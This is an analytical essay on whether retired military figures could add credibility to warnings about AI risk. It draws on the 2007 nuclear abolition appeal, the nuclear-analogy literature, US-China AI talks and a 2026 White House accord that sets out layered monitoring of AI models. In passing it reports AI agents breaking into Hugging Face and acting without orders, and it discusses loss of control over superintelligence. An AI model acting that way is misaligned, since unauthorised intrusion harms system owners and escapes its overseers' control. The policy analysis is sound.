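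In *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, the New York Times reporters Sanger and Volz found almost no substantive response in the capital by mid-September. An executive order from early summer let companies submit new models for a voluntary 30-day safety review, but it exempted open-source models. Until the week Coxon resigned, many lawmakers had thought of AI mainly as a matter of unpopular data centres. His posts then prompted Democrats and some Republicans to propose investigations. The October 2025 statement, which Mullen signed, had apparently made little impression on Congress. Coxon, an engineer, got its attention within days, though his timing helped, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only two months before.

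Coxon gave up his shares, but his motives still came under suspicion. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told Fox News that the warning was a coordinated media operation meant to scare the public into accepting regulation. A retired officer with no tie to the industry would be harder to accuse of that, but would still have to answer Meink's and Stanley's argument about China, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

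Some serving officials may agree with the warnings more than they can say publicly. Former officials told Sanger and Volz that people in the administration saw a need to do more about AI safety but did not want to cross the president. An anonymous respondent to the practitioners' survey in IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* predicted that safety would keep coming second to rapid development. Michael Garcia, a former associate chief of policy at the government's cybersecurity agency who left in June, described "a fear of getting ahead of the president" and said technology executives had called Trump to get policies changed or dropped.

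## Where does the comparison between nuclear and AI messengers hold, and where does it fail?

The four surprised people in 2007 because they asked their own country to work towards giving up its most powerful weapons. A retired officer who warns that AI is dangerous isn't surprising in that way, because warning about threats is part of an officer's job. Missing a real threat is usually worse than raising a false alarm, so a conscientious officer will often warn about dangers that never arrive.

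### A warning or a request for restraint

By the earlier arithmetic about treaties, such a warning should change a listener's estimate of the danger only slightly. Suppose an officer warns about 60 percent of the technologies that turn out to be gravely dangerous and 50 percent of those that don't. A listener who thought a technology had a 50 percent chance of being gravely dangerous should raise that estimate to 55 percent (60 out of 110) after hearing the warning. A listener who started at 10 percent should move to about 12 percent.

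Officers seldom ask their own government to hold back from a technology that a rival is pursuing. Suppose an officer does so for 30 percent of the technologies where restraint is wise and 5 percent of those where it is foolish. His request would then raise a listener's confidence that restraint is wise from 50 percent to 86 percent, or from 10 percent to 40 percent. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates, which is 1.2 for the alarm and 6 for the request. About ten officers, each deciding independently, would have to sound the alarm to shift a listener as far as one request for restraint.

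These numbers are invented, but they help to sort the real statements. Robert Dees wanted America to win the race with technology it controls, which is what people expect a retired general to ask for. Mike Mullen signed a call for everyone, including his own country, not to build something. His signature should count for much more than Dees's statement, provided people hear about it.

The Pentagon's enthusiasm for AI makes Mullen's position more surprising. Cameron Stanley, its digital chief, said in September that up to 2 million people a week were using the department's AI platform, MeriTalk reported. Before the platform existed, about 80,000 people in the department had used AI. But Mullen is asking the armed forces to give up less than the four did. They wanted to eliminate deployed weapons that American strategy relied on. A prohibition on superintelligence would not take any tools away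 from the platform's users, because it concerns systems that nobody has built yet. Mullen's request is therefore less telling than theirs.

### What officers know at first hand

The four had dealt in office with the weapons they wanted to abolish. Perry had rescued the Trident programme and Kissinger had reviewed the plans for nuclear war. By contrast, private companies build the most advanced AI, and few retired officers have worked inside one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and the leading role of private industry is a difference that comes up repeatedly in them. An admiral who warns that people could lose control of a superintelligent system is therefore usually relying on reading rather than direct experience.

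Officers know much more about what happens when a machine gives a commander bad information in a crisis. In November 2026 the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagined AI agents breaking into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure without orders. He wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Perry's false alarms posed much the same problem.

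Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, worries that commanders under pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He thinks there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI.) Retired officers are better placed than engineers to write those scenarios.

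When officers and diplomats talk about loss of control over AI, they mostly have to rely on what others know. Kissinger, for example, relied heavily on technology leaders, so a listener who has already heard those leaders should treat his warning as partly the same evidence.

### Who gains from the warning

An officer can get first-hand knowledge by joining an AI company as a director or adviser, but listeners will then wonder about his motives. It was harder to accuse the four of hoping to profit from abolition.

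Whether a commercial tie makes a statement less credible depends on whether the speaker stands to gain or lose money from what he recommends. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a former official works for a firm that sells safety tests, and he backs strict limits on AI in 50 percent of the cases where they are wise and 35 percent of those where they aren't. If the limits were otherwise equally likely to be wise or unwise, his support would raise the probability that they are wise to only 59 percent. An investor who would lose money from the same limits might back them in 20 percent of the wise cases and 2 percent of the unwise ones, and his support would raise the probability to 91 percent. By this reasoning, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, is less credible when he says that America must win, and more credible if he asks for limits that would hurt AI companies. Listeners can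 make these adjustments only if they know about the tie.

People on every side of the AI argument already accuse one another of having something to sell. Sanger and Volz reported that Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, said the cybersecurity industry had whipped up September's fears. Nvidia would itself sell fewer chips if AI development slowed. But Huang's accusation would still be awkward for any retired intelligence official who now works for a security firm, and it gives campaigners a fairly good test for choosing whom to approach.

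Serving officials also have an interest. Stanley told his audience that the Pentagon had "a great relationship with our frontier labs" and wanted to harness their commercial dominance. Apart from its quarrel with Anthropic, the department is a large customer of the companies it would be asked to restrain. A retired officer who depends on neither the companies nor the Pentagon is in the best position to be believed, but is also the least likely to know what the newest systems can do.

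### How the setting differs from 2007

The four made their proposal when American leaders no longer saw Russia as an enemy, whereas people who ask for limits on AI are doing so during a contest with China. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Each government can then believe that a pause would help the other. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks Beijing suspects that American talk of safety is a way to keep China in second place (War on the Rocks, *Triumph or Procrastination?*).

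For AI, 1946 may be a better guide than 2007. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The study contrasts this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. On this account, a retired American admiral who calls for a halt to AI development while his country leads may reassure Americans and make the Chinese more suspicious.

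The four also didn't have to persuade anyone that a nuclear bomb can destroy a city, because people had seen it happen in 1945. They could go straight to arguing about what to do. Someone who warns about superintelligence also has to argue that the danger exists, and experts disagree about whether it does. The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can do serious things nobody asked for, but it killed no one.

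Security officials have a tradition of acting on dangers they can't prove. After the attacks of September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney held that the government had to act on even a remote chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon, because the consequences would be so bad. Sanger and Volz compare this "1 percent doctrine" with Evan Hubinger's much higher estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. A former official who worked under Cheney's doctrine could fairly ask why the government should take AI risk less seriously. But a doctrine that justifies stopping AI development over a 1 percent chance of extinction also justifies racing over a 1 percent chance that China will gain a decisive lead, and it provides no way to judge which danger is worse.

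A defence figure's warning could also speed up AI development. In September more than 1,300 computer scientists called for a slower pace in a letter that deliberately echoed Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to Franklin Roosevelt about the potential power of the atom. Einstein wrote because he feared that Germany would build a bomb, and his letter helped start the research that produced the American one. A government that hears from a general that a technology is terribly powerful may decide to build it before its rivals do. The four did not run this risk, because the United States already had thousands of warheads.

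AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who owns it. Governments owned the weapons that the four wanted to abolish, and a president can order his own warheads dismantled, but to stop an AI company he needs a law or the company's consent. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all supported a slower pace, while the president rejected the concerns. The company heads may have meant only that each would slow down if the others did, and xAI and OpenAI kept competing. Still, the government is the reluctant party for now, as it was in 2007, and defence credentials carry more weight with a government than with an AI company.

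### The published argument over the nuclear comparison

Most of the published debate is about institutions, particularly whether AI needs an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), as OpenAI's Sam Altman and the UN secretary general, António Guterres, proposed in 2023. Afina and Lewis (2023) replied in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that the two technologies are too different for such an agency to work.

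AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a commentary that carries a disclaimer on behalf of the Defense Department, sets out three differences in detail:

- AI is useful almost everywhere, while the most important use of splitting the atom is a weapon.
- A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which a group of suppliers can withhold. The nearest equivalent in AI is advanced chips. One Taiwanese company makes most of the best ones, but smugglers have moved large numbers to China, Chinese firms may catch up, and better algorithms get more out of ordinary hardware.
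- A country either has the bomb or doesn't, and even a crude one changes how others treat it, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality.

The commentary recommends building on bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for widely used technologies.

These objections are strongest against a scheme to control all AI and weaker against limits on superintelligence. The commentary partly concedes this, since it allows that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, though it considers the idea ambiguous and unproven. The statement Mullen and Rice signed was specifically about superintelligence. Smuggling shows that chip controls are imperfect, but the commentary also accepts that export controls gain time, which is also what a government would want from a pause to develop safety tests.

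Critics often contrast nuclear technology, which supposedly has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses, with AI, which they say has none. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* replies from a historian's perspective that most crises over the spread of the bomb were disputes about where the line was. Governments drew it through years of negotiation and adopted the instruments that enough of them would accept, which weren't always the most reliable. The enrichment plants that worried the four are a good example.

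In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND Corporation report, Vermeer (2024) argues that the answer depends on how AI develops. A nuclear-style international structure may suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and relies on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. If dangerous AI becomes cheap, the rules for genetic engineering might be a better model. This seems the most sensible position in the dispute, but it means that a nuclear-style structure could suit today's largest AI systems and become unsuitable within a few years.

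Some supporters of the comparison rely on its familiarity. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses nuclear arms control as its main reference point, partly because both technologies may threaten human survival and partly because people who work on AI already share intuitions about deterrence. The paper explicitly puts clarity ahead of exact analogy. Shared intuitions make it easier to read, but they can be mistaken.

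The same history can also be used to support quite different policies. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) begins with Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 speech to the United Nations about the dangers of the atom and recommends clear federal rules that would secure American leadership. A defence figure who compares AI to the bomb may therefore lead his listeners to the opposite conclusion from his own.

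Hatz thinks that most critics overlook how researchers use the comparison. Researchers take from it a vocabulary for rivalry between great powers and lessons about what not to copy. Finding that an inspectorate like the IAEA would fail for AI is therefore useful. The comparison also makes bold proposals for AI easier to discuss, because serious people once considered putting atomic energy under an international authority. The four made nuclear abolition easier to discuss in 2007 by making it respectable among specialists. An admiral could do the same for a prohibition on superintelligence, even if warheads and software have almost nothing in common. He would still need some answer on verification, because respectable critics would ask for one.

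### Could Trump play Reagan's part?

Reagan did more for disarmament as president than any retired official, so campaigners might do better to persuade a hawk in office than to recruit retired ones. On 20 September 2026, three days before Xi Jinping arrived in Washington, Sanders (2026) asked Donald Trump to make "the deal of the century" with Xi. He wanted a treaty to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, citing Reagan and Gorbachev as the precedent.

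Trump is well placed to benefit from a hawk's advantage. He has been the most vocal opponent of limits on AI, so if he negotiated some, the opposition would lose its leader, as it did when Reagan signed the INF Treaty. Mattes and Weeks used China as the rival in their experiment with an imaginary president. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in America's lead gives him more leeway to approve talks. Chan also called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

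The US and Chinese governments have been talking since May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI, according to AFP's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the two governments particularly wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. This is close to what Kissinger and Allison had recommended, which was that the two rivals cooperate to stop a dangerous technology from spreading. The only real precedent was a 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden that people, not machines, must decide whether to fire nuclear weapons.

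At the September summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold the next talks by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They did not define an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an obvious trigger would be an autonomous agent getting into websites in either country without permission. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell the other side. Bresnick doubts the channel will be much use, because China finds it hard to share information during a crisis.

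Trump and Xi met again in mid-November at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. They also held their first three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin there, and the three agreed to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA reports that no written statement included this. Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, and said of super intelligence that the "problem is, it may be too super", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He gave no details or dates.

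The gap between what leaders say to each other and what gets written down is familiar from Reykjavik. In 1986 Reagan's officials left his boldest offer out of his own instructions. Nobody knows yet what Trump's officials will write, and his government is divided over China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has favoured selling it American chips, while Bessent is more hawkish.

The larger difference is in the two presidents' convictions. Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons long before he met Gorbachev. In September Trump said he had no concerns about extinction. By November he was saying "we have to be careful", but in the same remarks he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. His change of tone is real, since he had spent months arguing that limits would help China. It may last, or he may only have wanted to sound agreeable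 after a summit. Reagan also had Gorbachev, who wanted a deal badly enough to give up weapons for it, whereas Bresnick sees neither side as interested in slowing down AI.

### The White House accord and what came after

At home Trump relied on persuasion rather than law. On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

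Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or specify a common method of testing, so each company can choose its own auditor and tests. The signatories agreed to develop shared standards, which governments could later write into law. The accord is a much weaker safeguard than the arms control treaties of the Cold War, in which each side inspected the other because neither trusted the other.

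At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also aim for a board committee to review compliance by the end of January. These dates at least give outsiders something to check, which the appeal by the four never did for abolition.

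On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. If the government uses the word for any chatbot, the call to prohibit superintelligence that Mullen signed will seem to demand a ban on all AI, and he and the other signatories will have to keep explaining what they meant.

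Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, now leads the government's own assessment of AI. He chairs the "Super Intelligence Force" (Wasinger and Yang, *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (2026)), which Trump announced on 4 October. The group is meant to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by the start of February 2027 (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)). If Clayton took loss of control seriously in the report, it would have more influence inside the government than any letter from retired officers. But Trump set the group up to keep America ahead in the technology, which discourages anyone inclined to recommend restraint.

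### The case that defence voices could matter

The best argument for involving retired defence figures is still their authority on China, because objections about China do the most to block action. Mullen's career prepared him to judge how long it would take to notice Chinese cheating and whether the armed forces could cope in the meantime. If he said publicly that restraint was compatible with American security, he would offer evidence that listeners can't get from engineers.

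On this view, others have already warned of AI risk more expertly, so defence figures need only say that acting on those warnings is safe. Admiral Mullen and Robert Gates gave that assurance about New START in December 2010, just before the last Republican votes came in. An AI agreement with China would meet the same doubts in the Senate.

Defence figures are also suited to the subjects that Washington and Beijing are discussing. Sam Nunn worked in the Senate on joint warning centres with the Soviet Union, and an incident channel for AI raises similar questions about who answers the telephone and what counts as an emergency. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that an incident involving nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders, and people who have run such systems can say how fast that needs to be.

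### The case that they couldn't

Governments seem to have had plenty of credible warnings about AI. By September 2026 AI scientists, company heads and Jacob Coxon had all issued them, all with first-hand knowledge and several against their own financial interests. A one-page accord without legal force followed. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay doubting that people could keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, asked how many more such warnings lawmakers would need. A retired general who knows less about AI than Wang may only add another warning to the list.

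The general does have authority on China, but there he would face serving officials with equally good records and access to current intelligence, which he no longer has. Brown and Schlesinger offset much of the four's credibility in this way. He would also be advising an administration whose officials are afraid of getting ahead of the president.

No American messenger, however credible, can commit China to an agreement. Gorbachev's concessions did more than Reagan's reputation to produce the INF Treaty. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the present relationship allows.

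That last objection is very strong against a joint pause or a worldwide prohibition, but much weaker against measures the United States could adopt alone. Without waiting for Xi to agree, Congress could require American companies to report serious AI incidents, which Triolo considers a precondition for the channel with Beijing. People who have spent their lives in military chains of command also find this sort of rule easy to explain.
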